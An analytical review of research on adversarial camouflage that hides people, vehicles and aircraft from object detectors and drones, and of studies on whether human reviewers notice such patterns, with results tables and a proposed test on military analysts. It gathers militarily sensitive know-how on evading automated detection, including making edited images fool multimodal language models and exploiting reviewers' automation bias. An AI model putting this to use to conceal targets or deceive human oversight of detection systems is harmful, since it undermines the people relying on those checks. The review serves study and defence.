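Designers have two ways to keep a texture close to something people know. The first adds a term to the objective:

$$\min_{T}\; f(T) + \lambda\, g(T)$$

Here *f*(*T*) is the detector's average score for an object in texture *T*, as before, and *g*(*T*) grows as the texture departs from something familiar, such as a set of camouflage colours. The weight λ sets how much a departure counts in the search, from nothing at λ = 0 to so much at very large values that the detector's score hardly matters.

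The second way is to build the texture only from permitted parts, such as four fixed colours or one family of shapes. The search then can't produce purple swirls, however well they would fool the detector.

Neither restriction can strengthen the attack on the detector used in the search, because both remove options. For a fixed family of textures, this follows from the inequality behind the argument for garish paint. For a penalty, let *T*₁ be the best texture at weight λ₁ and *T*₂ the best at a larger weight λ₂. Each wins at its own weight, so

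$$f(T_1)+\lambda_1 g(T_1) \le f(T_2)+\lambda_1 g(T_2)$$
$$f(T_2)+\lambda_2 g(T_2) \le f(T_1)+\lambda_2 g(T_1)$$

Adding the two lines gives (λ₂ − λ₁)(*g*(*T*₂) − *g*(*T*₁)) ≤ 0, so *T*₂ looks at least as familiar as *T*₁. The first line then gives *f*(*T*₁) ≤ *f*(*T*₂), so the detector scores the more familiar texture at least as high. The proof assumes that the search finds the best texture each time, which real searches often fail to do.

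It also doesn't show how much weaker the attack becomes. Many different textures can fool the same detector, and if some of them look like camouflage, the designer can use one of those and the attack loses very little strength.

### Polygons in camouflage colours

A Voronoi diagram divides a surface among a set of points, and each spot takes the colour of the nearest point. This makes a patchwork of straight-edged polygons, similar to the "splinter" camouflage that some armies have worn. For *Structured Adversarial Camouflage via Voronoi Diagrams* (2026), researchers at the German institute Fraunhofer IOSB fixed the colours in advance and let the search move only the points. With 256 points, the search had 512 numbers to adjust, compared with 196,608 for a pattern of the same size (256 by 256 pixels) in which the red, green and blue values of every pixel can vary independently.

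They designed the patterns against YOLOv10, a fast and fairly recent detector, and laid them over the clothes of computer-rendered people. They compared these with random polygons in the same colours, a good baseline because only the arrangement differed. They measured average precision, a score from 0 to 1 that falls when a detector misses people or reports people who aren't there. Across five palettes, the score was between 0.59 and 0.70 with the random patterns and between 0.26 and 0.29 with the designed ones. A dark night-time palette gave the largest drop, from 0.70 to 0.26.

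The patterns also worked on other detectors from the same family, YOLOv9 to YOLOv12, with an average drop of 0.37. The drop for the most resistant model was only 0.18. Because these detectors are closely related, an army that faced unrelated software could expect a smaller drop.

Coverage mattered a great deal. When the researchers pasted a pattern over each person in the photographs as a rectangle, instead of covering the clothes, average precision fell by at most 0.06.

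The effect also depended on colour. When the researchers kept the shapes but swapped in another palette, it almost vanished. An army that wanted to recolour its woodland pattern for the desert would therefore have to run the search again. Changing one colour weakened the effect less, though lightening a single dark green still raised the detector's average precision by about 0.17. Fading, dust and printing also change colours, but nobody printed these patterns to find out how much that matters.

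The paper explicitly does not claim physical stealth, which it says would need controlled studies with people. But its conclusion calls the patterns indistinguishable from regular Voronoi patterns to a human observer. That is plausible, since both are irregular polygons in the same colours, but the researchers did not test it. The resemblance would also help an army only if its soldiers already wore random polygon patterns. The paper leaves imitating a real uniform, such as the spotted German Flecktarn, to future work.

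### Clothing designed for drone views

*VFACamou* uses the penalty method. Its appearance term compares the texture with a set of reference colours, including jungle green, desert yellow and urban grey, and keeps local contrast near a chosen level. Its most effective texture was designed against Faster R-CNN, an older and widely used detector, and caused that detector to miss the wearer 93 per cent of the time in simulation.

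A second texture, designed against YOLOv8, did much worse, succeeding 67 per cent of the time against YOLOv8 itself and 14 per cent against YOLOv9. In that comparison an earlier method, UV-Attack, did better against five of the eight detectors. The VFACamou paper cites UV-Attack in its criticism of unnatural textures, so this may be a case where the stranger-looking pattern transfers better. When the textures were designed against Faster R-CNN, however, VFACamou did better than UV-Attack against all eight.

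The paper shows the success rates for five detectors in the outdoor drone test only as a chart. Training used simulated views from 2 to 18 degrees above the horizontal, which suits a drone approaching low and from some distance. A drone camera pointed straight down captures mostly head and shoulders.

As evidence that the shirt looks natural, the researchers report a colour similarity of 75 per cent with the appearance term and 64 per cent without it. This measures whether the shirt has the right colours, but they could still be arranged in a strange pattern. The researchers did not ask people whether the shirt looked natural. The abstract mentions "reducing human detection rates", but the experiments measured how often detectors, not human observers, found people. The researchers also give no success rate without the appearance term, so its effect on the attack's success is unknown.

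### Vehicles repainted in photographs

Both of those designs are for people. *In-the-Wild Camouflage Attack on Vehicle Detectors through Controllable Image Editing*, from Carnegie Mellon University, the U.S. Army Research Laboratory and Florida State University, uses an image generator to repaint cars, boats and aircraft in real photographs. The new appearance comes either from the area right around the vehicle or from something common in that kind of scene, such as grass in the countryside. The search lowers the detector's score, while other terms in the objective preserve the vehicle's shape and stop its colours from drifting.

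The team attacked Faster R-CNN and the newer, transformer-based ViTDet. It compared its method with AdvCAM and Diff-PGD, two earlier methods that imitate a reference picture. It also tried its own method without the term that attacks the detector, which amounts to ordinary colour-matching. The table gives average precision in per cent for vehicles matched to their immediate surroundings.

| | Ground photos, Faster R-CNN | Ground photos, ViTDet | Aerial photos, Faster R-CNN | Aerial photos, ViTDet |
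|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered vehicle | 85.6 | 91.4 | 98.3 | 97.8 |
| Colour-matching only | 67.2 | 73.6 | 92.4 | 85.2 |
| AdvCAM | 64.7 | 70.5 | 90.5 | 84.1 |
| Diff-PGD | 61.1 | 68.5 | 73.2 | 62.3 |
| Full method | 15.0 | 19.2 | 18.3 | 13.7 |

Colour-matching alone reduced detection fairly little, and the attack term caused most of the drop. The main exception was ViTDet on aerial photographs, where style taken from the wider scene cut average precision from 97.8 to 52.9 per cent on its own.

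The edited pictures also fooled models that the team had not designed them to fool. The team asked multimodal language models, which take pictures as well as text, whether an image contained a vehicle. On aerial photographs, the edits reduced the models' accuracy from 96 per cent to about 11 per cent. Replacing a detector with a general-purpose model might therefore not solve the problem.

These results are stronger for pictures than for paint. The generator edits one photograph at a time, from one viewpoint, and does not produce a scheme that a crew could spray on all sides of a truck. A truck matched to its immediate surroundings would also need repainting whenever it moved. To test whether the other version had this problem, the team pasted repainted vehicles into new backgrounds of the same type. Average precision was still only 38.2 per cent, against 99.5 for plain vehicles.

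Its physical test took place in a nearly dark room, where the team projected the edited images onto 3D-printed models (the cars were 18 centimetres long) and photographed them. All 15 attempts counted as successes, but only because the team had set very high confidence thresholds, 0.948 for the aerial scenes and 0.806 for the others. It had chosen these thresholds because they gave the best balance of misses and false alarms on ordinary pictures. The team reported scores below 0.55 in one group of pictures and below 0.71 in another, so a detector with a threshold of 0.5 might have reported some of those vehicles.

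The team ran two studies with people but did not ask in either whether anything looked suspicious. In the first, participants chose the edited vehicle that best matched the style of a reference area. When the reference was the vehicle's surroundings, they chose the new method in 53 per cent of cases and Diff-PGD in 37 per cent, though on aerial photographs they chose the two about equally often. When the reference was an object from the scene, they chose the new method in 85 per cent of cases. In the second study, participants picked the most natural of three edited vehicles. They chose the full method in 71 per cent of aerial cases and 95 per cent of ground cases, but the alternatives were versions of the same method with parts removed.

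Participants couldn't choose an unaltered vehicle in either study. Even a close match to the reference may not look ordinary. In one of the team's examples, cars in a parking lot are made to look like trees. They may match trees very well, but a reviewer who noticed such a car would probably look again.

### AdvCaT and random camouflage

The best-known test of ordinary-looking clothing is an older paper, *Physically Realizable Natural-Looking Clothing Textures Evade Person Detectors via 3D Modeling* (Hu, Chu and colleagues, 2023). It introduced adversarial camouflage texture (AdvCaT), which imitates digital camouflage, the kind made of small squares in a few colours, and uses Voronoi diagrams to shape the patches. The control was a random camouflage texture on the same clothes.

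| Attack success rate | Random camouflage | AdvCaT |
|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN, simulated | 0.85% | 99.36% |
| YOLOv3, simulated | 3.31% | 94.53% |
| Deformable DETR, simulated | 5.76% | 88.77% |
| Faster R-CNN, real clothing | 0.00% | 85.94% |

In the control, camouflage by itself barely affected the detectors, so the arrangement of the patches must have made the difference. For the last row, three people wearing the clothes turned slowly 3 metres from a camera, indoors and outdoors, which gave 192 frames for each outfit. A version designed without simulating how cloth bends and stretches succeeded in only 19 per cent of frames.

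Each AdvCaT figure comes from a pattern made for that detector. The pattern made for Faster R-CNN succeeded only 28 per cent of the time against YOLOv3, according to the paper's full table (the main text says 23), but 92 per cent of the time against Mask R-CNN, a close relative of Faster R-CNN.

Hu and colleagues showed 93 people pictures of eight T-shirts and asked them to rate how natural each looked, from 1 (not natural at all) to 7 (very natural). The adversarial design AdvCaT scored 4.89, close to one T-shirt with a common texture (5.05) and well below another (6.08). The five other adversarial designs scored significantly lower than AdvCaT.

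That is good evidence that a person would accept the shirt as a shirt, but weaker evidence about a soldier, because the raters judged a garment on a web page, where any camouflage T-shirt is normal. An analyst who knows what the enemy's uniform looks like applies a stricter standard. The raters also didn't have to pick out the shirts designed to fool software.

Hu and colleagues also found that which pattern appears more effective can depend on the scoring rule. If a detection had to overlap the correct rectangle by at least half, AdvTexture, a much more conspicuous design from 2022, succeeded against Faster R-CNN 99.98 per cent of the time and AdvCaT 99.52 per cent. When almost any overlapping rectangle counted as a detection, AdvTexture's rate fell to 1.44 per cent and AdvCaT's only to 95.18. As with the patches on RAND's Jeep, nearly all of AdvTexture's successes under the first rule would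 still have left a rectangle on the reviewer's screen, so requiring half overlap can make garish patterns look more effective than they are.

Results for AdvCaT also vary widely with who runs the test. Hu and colleagues report 99 per cent success against Faster R-CNN, while *VFACamou* reports under 4 per cent against the same detector, with the same overlap and confidence thresholds. The later test used more varied poses and its own simulated views, which might explain some of the gap, but *VFACamou* doesn't discuss the discrepancy. Researchers also have little reason to spend weeks tuning a rival's method. Comparisons between a pattern and its random version, made by the same people on the same pictures, therefore deserve more trust than rankings of competing methods.

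### What the restriction costs

A researcher could measure how much looking ordinary weakens an attack by running one method several times and changing only the limit on appearance. Lyu, Zhou and colleagues (2024) came close to this in *CNCA*, with a texture for cars. They gave an image generator a written description, "yellow black graffiti", and added an adversarial signal, limiting its size to keep the picture close to the description. They loosened this limit step by step and tested the resulting textures on a simulated Audi against the YOLOv3 detector.

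| Limit on the adversarial signal | Average precision (lower means a stronger attack) | Average rank for naturalness (5 is best) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.606 | 4.79 |
| 0.5 | 0.449 | 3.54 |
| 1 | 0.479 | 3.33 |
| 1.5 | 0.481 | 1.46 |
| None | 0.520 | 1.71 |

The paper describes a trade-off between how natural the texture looks and how well it fools the detector. The detector's average precision for an ordinary car was 0.712. The texture lowered this by 0.106 at the tightest limit and by 0.263 at the next, where people ranked it as clearly less natural.

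After that the numbers stop behaving. Loosening the limit further made the texture look worse and fool the detector less. This can't be because the good textures had gone, since a looser limit still allows everything that a tighter one does. The search must have failed to find them. A designer with an imperfect search may therefore lose nothing by accepting some limit on appearance, and may even gain. (The table has one texture for each limit, so the small difference between 0.479 and 0.481 means nothing.)

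The ranks show which of five textures people preferred, and the survey also asked how well each one fitted the description. A high rank therefore doesn't mean that a texture looks ordinary. A rank of 4.79 means that nearly everyone put that texture first as yellow and black graffiti, which would be an unusual finish for an army truck.

In a separate survey, Lyu and colleagues asked 45 people to rate pictures of cars from 1 to 5 for naturalness. Their own camouflage scored 2.84, which was higher than four earlier adversarial designs (1.84 to 2.11) but well below the 4.68 for a normal car. Averaged over six detectors, the new camouflage fooled the software about as well as the best of the earlier designs, so looking more natural did not make it less effective.

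Another description, zebra stripes, gave the weakest attack of the six tested, leaving the detector with an average precision of 0.561. The test used a computed texture on a simulated Audi, so it is poor evidence about hand-painted Russian trucks.

AdvCaT has a similar control, which sets how far the search may depart from a random camouflage pattern. Loosening it strengthened the attack, but the researchers said the pattern looked "somehow strange" at the loosest setting. They chose an intermediate value by eye, without asking raters.

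Small patches seem to lose more of their effect when they are made to look plain. In *Adversarial Patch Camouflage against Aerial Detection*, Adhikari, den Hollander and colleagues (2020) worked with the Dutch defence ministry on hiding parked aircraft from YOLOv2, a detector that was already old. In edited aerial photographs, a patch a tenth as wide and as long as the aircraft's bounding box cut average precision to 37.8 per cent, against 94.0 for a patch of random noise. When they added a term that discouraged strong colours, much of the effect disappeared. In *The Weaknesses of Adversarial Camouflage in Overhead Imagery*, the more transparent of 24 patches also generally did less to hide vehicles.

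A patch that small has much less room to make up for lost colour than a pattern that covers a whole garment or vehicle, which may be why the Voronoi patterns failed as rectangles but worked as clothes.

The most recent clothing study, *AdvTiles* (Wang, Long and colleagues, 2026), supports this. The team, which includes researchers from the Chinese Academy of Military Science, assembled camouflage from small tiles in a few set colours, using rules that make neighbouring tiles join up. In simulation it fooled YOLOv5 97.5 per cent of the time, compared with 73.6 per cent for AdvCaT and 12.8 per cent for random camouflage. The team also repeated conspicuous patterns from earlier work over the whole outfit, and the best three scored between 94.6 and 97.2 per cent. Looking like camouflage therefore did not measurably reduce the success rate in this test.

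The comparison slightly favours the tiles, because two of those three patterns began as small patches that weren't designed to cover an outfit. A fairer test would repeat the tile search without the camouflage rules. The researchers also made real clothes, which fooled the detector more than 90 per cent of the time from most angles, while ordinary camouflage had almost no effect. In simulation, the success rate fell from 96 per cent at 3 metres to 61 per cent at 9 metres. Wang and colleagues describe the pattern as natural-looking, but they report no ratings from people.

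A designer who knows the detector can probably make clothing look like camouflage with little loss of effectiveness. The evidence for vehicles is weaker. The image-editing attack was not tested with real paint, and raters could easily tell CNCA's cars from a normal one.

### Markings, mud and objects on the ground

Besides camouflage, a pattern on or near a truck might pass as a unit number, a splash of mud, a replaced panel or roadside rubbish. Hardly anyone seems to have published tests of these other disguises, although relevant work may be secret or hard to find.

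*Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models* (2026) suggests that future work may explore disguising a patch as a common pattern. The researchers only smoothed their patches and blended them with clothing texture, and they admit that the patches could look more natural.

The closest thing to a real test is the decoy attack in *Dynamic Deception* (2026), where pedestrians carry patches that make a self-driving car's software report a stop sign. The designers wanted each patch to look like something recognisable other than a stop sign, so they optimised it partly for closeness to a chosen picture. They first tried several pictures, including a mountain scene, with poor results. A red camellia worked because its colour and structure are closer to those of a stop sign.

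So the disguise had to share some features with the object the detector was supposed to find. If that holds for military decoys, a panel that looks like scrap to people but that software classifies as a tank would probably need scrap with some tank-like shapes in it, and those shapes might make a reviewer suspicious too.

Researchers have studied patterns on the ground more, but not as disguises. *Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector* (2021) describes printed patches for car roofs and for the ground around cars, and *CBA* (2023) changes only the background around parked aircraft. According to *A Survey on Physical Adversarial Attack in Computer Vision* (2022), Du and colleagues placed printed patches around or near their targets and lowered the detector's score by 25 to 85 per cent. Adhikari and colleagues found that a large patch beside an aircraft cut average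 precision only to 83.3 per cent, from 99.0 per cent with random noise, while a patch of the same size on top of the aircraft cut it to 5.6 per cent.

These experiments suggest that something lying next to a vehicle can help hide it, but none seems to have used anything designed to look like clutter. *The Weaknesses of Adversarial Camouflage in Overhead Imagery* also leaves open whether a simple pattern in an empty field could make software report a full parking lot.

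Markings may be harder to exploit than camouflage. A unit number has a prescribed shape, colour and position, so a search for a pattern that fools the detector can change very little, whereas camouflage is already irregular. Mud is irregular too, but it comes in a narrow range of browns and changes shade as it dries. That change could matter, because a single colour that was too light undid a good part of the effect in the Voronoi experiments.

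## What human observers notice

Designers often describe an adversarial pattern as natural or stealthy without testing that claim on people. *Towards Benchmarking and Assessing Visual Naturalness of Physical World Adversarial Attacks* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 48 physical attacks and found that 20 of the papers stressed how natural or stealthy the attack looked. Eleven of those 20 reported no experiment to support the claim. Only five tested it on people, using very different methods and often without a normal object for comparison.

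These tests, and most of the later ones, measure whether something looks natural. Few researchers have studied whether a reviewer who sees the pattern becomes suspicious, which matters more to a truck's owner.

### Ratings of photographs and cars

*Adversarial Camouflage* (Duan, Ma and colleagues, 2020) introduced AdvCam, which steers a pattern towards a reference picture. In an online test, 130 people viewed altered photographs of five kinds of object, including mailboxes and cannons, one at a time. They labelled each photograph either "natural and realistic" or "not natural or realistic".

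| Change to the photograph | Called natural and realistic |
|---|---|
| Conventional adversarial patch | 19.0% |
| Small change to every pixel (limit 16/255) | 77.3% |
| Large change in a natural style (AdvCam) | 80.7% |

The last two figures each have a standard error of about 1.5 percentage points, so the gap between them could easily be chance. People still accepted the large changes about as often as the tiny ones, which is good evidence that a change doesn't have to be small for people to accept it.

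Duan and colleagues give no figure for unaltered photographs, so the 80.7 per cent for AdvCam's pictures is hard to interpret. If people call 82 per cent of normal photographs natural, AdvCam's pictures passed almost as often. If they call 98 per cent natural, about one AdvCam picture in six looked wrong to someone who would have accepted the original.

The 77.3 per cent also applies only to image files, because nobody rated the printed versions. When Duan and colleagues printed their patterns and photographed them with a phone, the small pixel changes stopped working. For a picture of tree bark to be classified as a street sign, they had to raise the limit on pixel changes eightfold, to 128/255, which made the changes plainly visible.

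Two studies of painted cars reached opposite conclusions about which attack looks better. One of the attacks, DAS, builds a car's texture around a familiar picture, such as a smiling face, partly to avoid attracting people's attention. Its designers asked 106 people to rate the naturalness of four textures from 1 to 10, and reported 60.4 per cent for DAS and 43.4 per cent for an older attack, MeshAdv. They describe the 60.4 per cent as a share of participants, but they collected scores, so it isn't clear what the percentages measure. They didn't include an unpainted car for comparison.

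Li and colleagues then ran a much larger test. They rendered 2,688 images in a driving simulator, showing an unaltered car, a car with harmless decoration, and cars carrying five different attacks, among them DAS, MeshAdv and AdvCam. They recruited 126 people on a university campus. Each person rated 320 images, looking at each for 2.5 seconds while an eye tracker followed their gaze and then rating it from 1 to 5. MeshAdv had the highest naturalness score of the five attacks, at 2.77, so DAS came out below it. The unaltered car scored 3.93. (A perfect 5 was probably out of reach, because even the unaltered car was a computer rendering.)

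The viewpoint may explain part of the reversal. Changing the distance, angle or lighting improved ratings by as much as 35 per cent, and affected some attacks more than others. UPC looked more natural than AdvCam overall, but AdvCam looked more natural from 10 metres, so a ranking based on one view can fail to hold from another. Li and colleagues also had to recreate the attacks, and their textures may have looked better or worse than the originals.

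Cars with the pattern looked more natural from further away. This should help an owner who worries that people in distant aircraft will notice the pattern, but distance also weakens its effect on software, as it did for the patches on RAND's Jeep.

People rated a car as less natural when their gaze, recorded by an eye tracker, was more concentrated or stayed more on the car. Li and colleagues suggest designing patterns that direct people's eyes elsewhere. That might work, but the correlation doesn't establish it, since an odd-looking car could cause both the staring and the low rating. DAS was meant to escape attention, but people's gaze on it was no different from their gaze on the other attacks. A reviewer who opens a picture because the detector has drawn a rectangle on a truck will also look at the truck whatever its pattern.

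Automatic measures are not yet a good substitute for asking people. Designers sometimes use them to avoid surveys, as *VFACamou* did with colour similarity. Li and colleagues compared several such measures with people's ratings using rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings agree perfectly and 0 when they are unrelated. A neural-network measure of the kind used in *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* had a correlation of only 0.11, and the best existing measure reached 0.46. A model that Li and colleagues trained on the ratings themselves reached 0.75 on simulated images but 0.43 on real photographs.

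### Worn signs and separate patches

Mud, rust and chipped paint are among the most plausible disguises for a pattern on a truck, but the closest test of them used traffic signs. In *Adversarial Wear and Tear*, Irshad, Lee and colleagues (2025) trained an image generator on photographs of damaged signs to add cracks, corrosion, peeling paint or dirt to clean ones. They then searched for damage that made a classifier misread the sign. Averaged across eight classifiers, the attack succeeded 91 per cent of the time on one set of signs and 93 per cent on another.

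Thirty-two people rated the results from 1 (highly unrealistic) to 5 (highly realistic), with no time limit. Real signs scored 4.17 and the artificially worn ones 3.66. Two attacks that use light scored much lower, with laser beams at 2.17 and shadows at 1.66.

Irshad and colleagues say the worn signs closely match real ones. Their statistical test shows only that ratings differed somewhere among the four kinds of sign, not whether people could distinguish real signs from worn ones. Still, a gap of half a point is less than half the gap between MeshAdv and the unaltered car. People expect outdoor signs to deteriorate, so they can easily explain the damage. They would probably accept damage to an army truck just as readily, though nobody has tested a truck, and these attacks fooled classifiers rather than detectors.

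Context matters even more for a patch that someone has to attach to something. In *Patch of Invisibility*, Lapid, Mizrahi and Sipper (2023) used a generator trained on ordinary photographs to make patches that hide people from detectors. They asked 40 people to rate the naturalness of nine patches from 1 to 7, then converted the results to percentages. Their own patches averaged 72.3 per cent, compared with 59.6 per cent for an earlier generator-based method and 14.6 per cent for a method that did little to make patches look natural.

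The ranking of the methods could easily change, because each was tested with only three patches. The earlier method's patches scored 25, 54 and 100 per cent, so replacing the worst of them could have put that method ahead. The percentages are also probably relative, so the score of 72.3 per cent doesn't mean that 72.3 per cent of people found a patch natural. One patch scored exactly 0 and another exactly 100, which would be very unlikely with 40 people unless the conversion to percentages set the lowest score to 0 and the highest to 100.

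Lapid and colleagues defined a natural image for participants as one that depicts the real world with realistic lighting and structure. A sharp photograph of a dog is very natural by that definition, but it would look much less natural on the side of an ammunition truck.

### Seeing something odd without suspecting an attack

One study, *FlyTrap* (2025), separated what catches the eye from what arouses suspicion. It describes umbrellas with printed patterns that interfere with a drone following a person. The drone keeps its distance using the size of the rectangle its software draws around the person. The patterns make the rectangle shrink, so the drone flies closer, perhaps near enough for the person to catch it in a net. One of the umbrellas worked on three consumer drones.

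The researchers showed 200 Americans a video of a crowd on a dry day in which one person held an umbrella. Of these viewers, 116 did not notice the umbrella, 65 noticed it but paid it little attention, and 19 paid it special attention. The participants then compared nine umbrellas, eight of them ordinary products. The adversarial umbrella tied for third most eye-catching, but only 10 people chose it as the most suspicious, and three thought someone might use it for something illegal. Most of those who found it suspicious thought its pattern was unusual.

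*FlyTrap* asked people to pick the single most suspicious umbrella, so someone who distrusted three could name only one. Some of the 95 per cent who did not pick the adversarial umbrella may therefore have found it suspicious, although *FlyTrap* reports that they did not. If everyone had chosen at random, about 22 people would have picked it. The result is decent evidence that it was no more suspicious than ordinary umbrellas, even though people found it fairly eye-catching.

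People can also notice that something is wrong and blame the wrong cause. In the experiments for *Is It Real?* (2026), attackers manipulated virtual objects in mixed reality, where a display adds virtual objects to the user's view of a real room. Even when an attack was noticeably disruptive, participants blamed a bug in the system. In one test, most of the 26 participants walked around obstacles that they knew were virtual.

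An analyst who sees a strangely blotched truck could similarly blame a hurried paint job, bad light or a camera fault. Analysts probably do this more readily if they often see oddities, as users of experimental headsets often see bugs. A drone operator in Ukraine sees cages, nets and improvised paint every day, so a new oddity there has many more innocent explanations than it would in a peacetime photograph of a parade ground.

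The wording of a question can make people suspicious. To avoid this, *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (2025) asked 121 people only whether an image was "likely to appear in daily life". The attack makes pictures that software mistakes for traffic signs but people do not. Its designers credit the pictures' good ratings partly to elements such as pandas, which make them look like everyday artwork. A good rating on this question may mean little for an army, because a panda mural that looks normal in a city would stand out on a howitzer.

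The results also depend on the task participants are given, not just the wording. *In-the-Wild Camouflage Attack on Vehicle Detectors through Controllable Image Editing* defines stealthiness partly as avoiding patterns that attract human attention, but its participants were already looking at the vehicles, so their choices couldn't show which patterns would have attracted their attention.

### Drivers on altered roads

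Studies of drivers come closer to a reviewer's job because participants have to decide whether to act. For *Dirty Road Can Attack* (2020), Sato, Shen and colleagues designed a road patch, covered in what looks like dirt, that makes a car's automated lane centering steer out of its lane. They asked 100 drivers to imagine that the car was steering itself, showed them the view ahead at points from 3 seconds to 1 second before the attack succeeded, and asked at each point whether they would take over. The researchers told the drivers that the survey was about road surfaces and did not mention attacks.

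Driver handbooks suggest that people need about 2.5 seconds to react to a hazard. In the study by Sato and colleagues, fewer than 20 per cent of drivers would have taken over by 2.5 seconds before the end, even with the most visible of three dirt patterns. One second before the end, the share was still under 25 per cent. The study also tested a clean road patch, a control that most other studies lack. At 2.5 and 3 seconds before the end, the two less visible patterns caused about as many takeovers as the clean patch, under 15 per cent.

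These drivers may well have seen the dirt. The white marks on the most visible patch were dense and prominent, and most people apparently thought the car could cope with a dirty road, which is the reaction an inconspicuous pattern has to produce. The true figure for all drivers might be higher, because Sato and colleagues excluded anyone who would have taken over on the unaltered road, and those people are presumably the most cautious.

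*Runtime Stealthy Perception Attacks against DNN-based Adaptive Cruise Control Systems* (2023) later reported a very different result, with 80 per cent of participants saying they would take over after seeing a physical patch from earlier research. Its survey asked whether people noticed anything abnormal that would prompt them to take control, which encourages them to look for a problem. The patch and the way it was shown also differed, so the question may not explain the whole gap. But if such changes can move the result from under 25 to 80 per cent, a figure from one survey is weak evidence of what a military reviewer would do.

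The most useful driver study for this purpose also measured false alarms. *On the Vulnerability of Lane Detectors to Physical Shadow Attack* (2024) describes a panel with long slots beside a road. Sunlight through the slots makes bright strips in the panel's shadow, and the car detects the strips as lane markings. Licensed drivers, who thought the study was about weather, watched simulated driving videos and pressed the space bar whenever something seemed abnormal.

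The drivers missed the strips in 85 per cent of trials on a wet road and in 80 per cent on a clear day. In clear-day videos with no attack, they pressed nothing in 86 per cent of trials. So they reacted in 20 per cent of clear-day trials with the strips and in 14 per cent without them. Psychologists often combine two such rates into a measure of sensitivity called d′:

$$d' = z(\text{hit rate}) - z(\text{false alarm rate})$$

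Here *z* converts a percentage into a position on the standard bell curve. A person who can't tell the two situations apart has a d′ of 0, and one who reacts to 69 per cent of attacks and 31 per cent of normal scenes has a d′ of about 1. These drivers have a d′ of −0.84 − (−1.08) = 0.24, which is very low.

That figure is probably a little too low. The researchers counted reactions to the strips only while the strips were present, but counted a press at any time in the control videos. Over an equally short interval, the false alarm rate would be below 14 per cent and d′ would be higher. The drivers missed most of the strips even though the road was empty and the car was moving at about 10 kilometres an hour.

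### Why a natural look may not satisfy an analyst

The people who rated these pictures judged whether an object could plausibly exist, whereas an imagery analyst wants to know what the object is, whose it is and what it is doing there. An analyst would be suspicious of a natural-looking baker's van if it were parked next to a missile launcher, but might find nothing significant in a tank that looks odd because it has a door from another tank.

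The participants in these studies were mostly students, drivers and online workers, and the scenes were civilian. Unlike military analysts, they had no enemy paint schemes to remember, no earlier pictures of the same depot and no target to confirm. Their ratings can help a designer rule out textures that nobody would accept but, as with the AdvCaT shirt, can't establish that an analyst would accept a particular texture.

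Training could make an analyst more or less likely to notice an adversarial pattern. Someone who knows that an army uses three shades of green in rounded blotches may notice a fourth shade or a straight edge that a student would ignore. But the same analyst has also seen hundreds of repainted, muddy and damaged vehicles and may be less surprised by another. No published study seems to have tested adversarial patterns on working imagery analysts, so we don't know which effect is larger.

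The closest thing to a test of experts is in *IAP* (2025), which tested 28 people with a background in machine learning, 82 per cent of whom were familiar with adversarial examples. Each participant saw 20 pairs of pictures, an original beside an altered version, and said which was altered. They correctly picked out a conventional patch 94.5 per cent of the time and the paper's new, nearly invisible patch 4.2 per cent of the time. Their knowledge helped them find the conventional patch, as did having the original for comparison, which a reviewer rarely has.

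Alterations are harder to spot without the original image, even for people who know what to look for. In *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (2026), participants labeled 50 single images as altered or clean, knowing that some were altered. They identified 42 per cent of the altered images when the limit on pixel changes was 16/255, and 27.4 per cent when it was 8/255. The changes were made to image files, so these percentages don't apply to attacks that use paint. The test is still useful because it shows what happens after an army warns its reviewers that someone is tampering with the pictures.

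### Rare targets, short looks and trusted software

In most of these studies, people saw attacks often. Five of the seven kinds of car in the simulator carried one. A reviewer, however, might check vehicles for weeks without seeing an adversarial pattern, and people are bad at spotting things that rarely appear. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (Wolfe and colleagues, 2005), volunteers looked for tools among other objects in cluttered pictures, a task similar to checking luggage. They missed 7 per cent of the tools when half of the pictures contained one. When only one picture in 100 did, they missed 30 per cent and were quicker to decide that nothing was there.

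Correct suspicions are also less useful when patterns are rare. Suppose 100 of 10,000 trucks carry a pattern, and reviewers query trucks at the same rates as the drivers did, 20 per cent for patterned trucks and 14 per cent for ordinary ones. They would query 20 patterned trucks and 1,386 ordinary ones. Only 1.4 per cent of the queries would concern a real pattern, and whoever followed them up would soon lose interest. A pattern could therefore stay secret even after reviewers had queried it many times.

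Participants in the simulated car study had 2.5 seconds for each picture, while those who rated the worn signs had no time limit. The gap between real and altered objects was smaller for the signs, but cars and signs differ too much for this to show that viewing time doesn't matter. An operator following a moving truck on a small screen and an analyst enlarging a still photograph could easily disagree about whether the same paint looks ordinary.

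Reviewers also know what the software reported, which can affect what they see. Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine's answer when one's own judgement or other evidence should count for more. It could help the owner of a truck in two ways. If the detector reports nothing, a reviewer who sees the truck may doubt what they saw, or may never look closely. If the detector labels a heap of painted panels "truck", the reviewer may start looking for wheels and mistake something else for them.

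In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn tested reliance on software by giving 9,000 adults in nine countries an aircraft identification task, with advice from either a human analyst or an AI system. People who knew least about AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those who knew a little relied on it too much, and this tendency levelled off among those who knew most. If soldiers behave similarly, an introductory course on AI could make reviewers easier to deceive than no course would.

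That experiment tested aircraft identification by members of the public, who faced no consequences for mistakes, and it included no adversarial patterns. A military reviewer may be more careful when a wrong answer could kill someone, or may defer to the software even more when 50 other reports are waiting.

### An experiment with military reviewers

Existing studies of visual search already provide most of the methods needed for a direct test. *Assessment of Faster R-CNN in Man-Machine collaborative search* (2019) had people look for armed individuals among unarmed ones, either alone or with a detector's help, and recorded accuracy, viewing time and eye movements. In *Attention Allocation Aid for Visual Search* (2017), people searched for a person who might be holding a weapon. In the version where they could move their eyes freely, they saw each picture for 0.2 to 3.2 seconds, then rated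 their confidence from 1 to 10. *GANmouflage* (2022), a study of computer-designed camouflage, asked several hundred people to click on a hidden object as soon as they found it, and measured how often they missed it and how long they took to find it.

A military version would have working analysts and drone operators do their normal job on a few hundred short clips of aerial video, confirming the detector's reports and marking any targets it missed. They would believe the exercise was about ordinary target recognition. Among the clips, each would see one test truck painted in one of four ways.

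| Paint on the test truck | Reason for including it |
|---|---|
| The army's standard camouflage | Shows how often reviewers query a normal truck |
| Random shapes in the same colours | Shows how they react to any unfamiliar camouflage |
| An adversarial pattern in the same colours | Shows whether the designed arrangement itself adds suspicion |
| A garish adversarial pattern | Checks that reviewers would report something strange at all |

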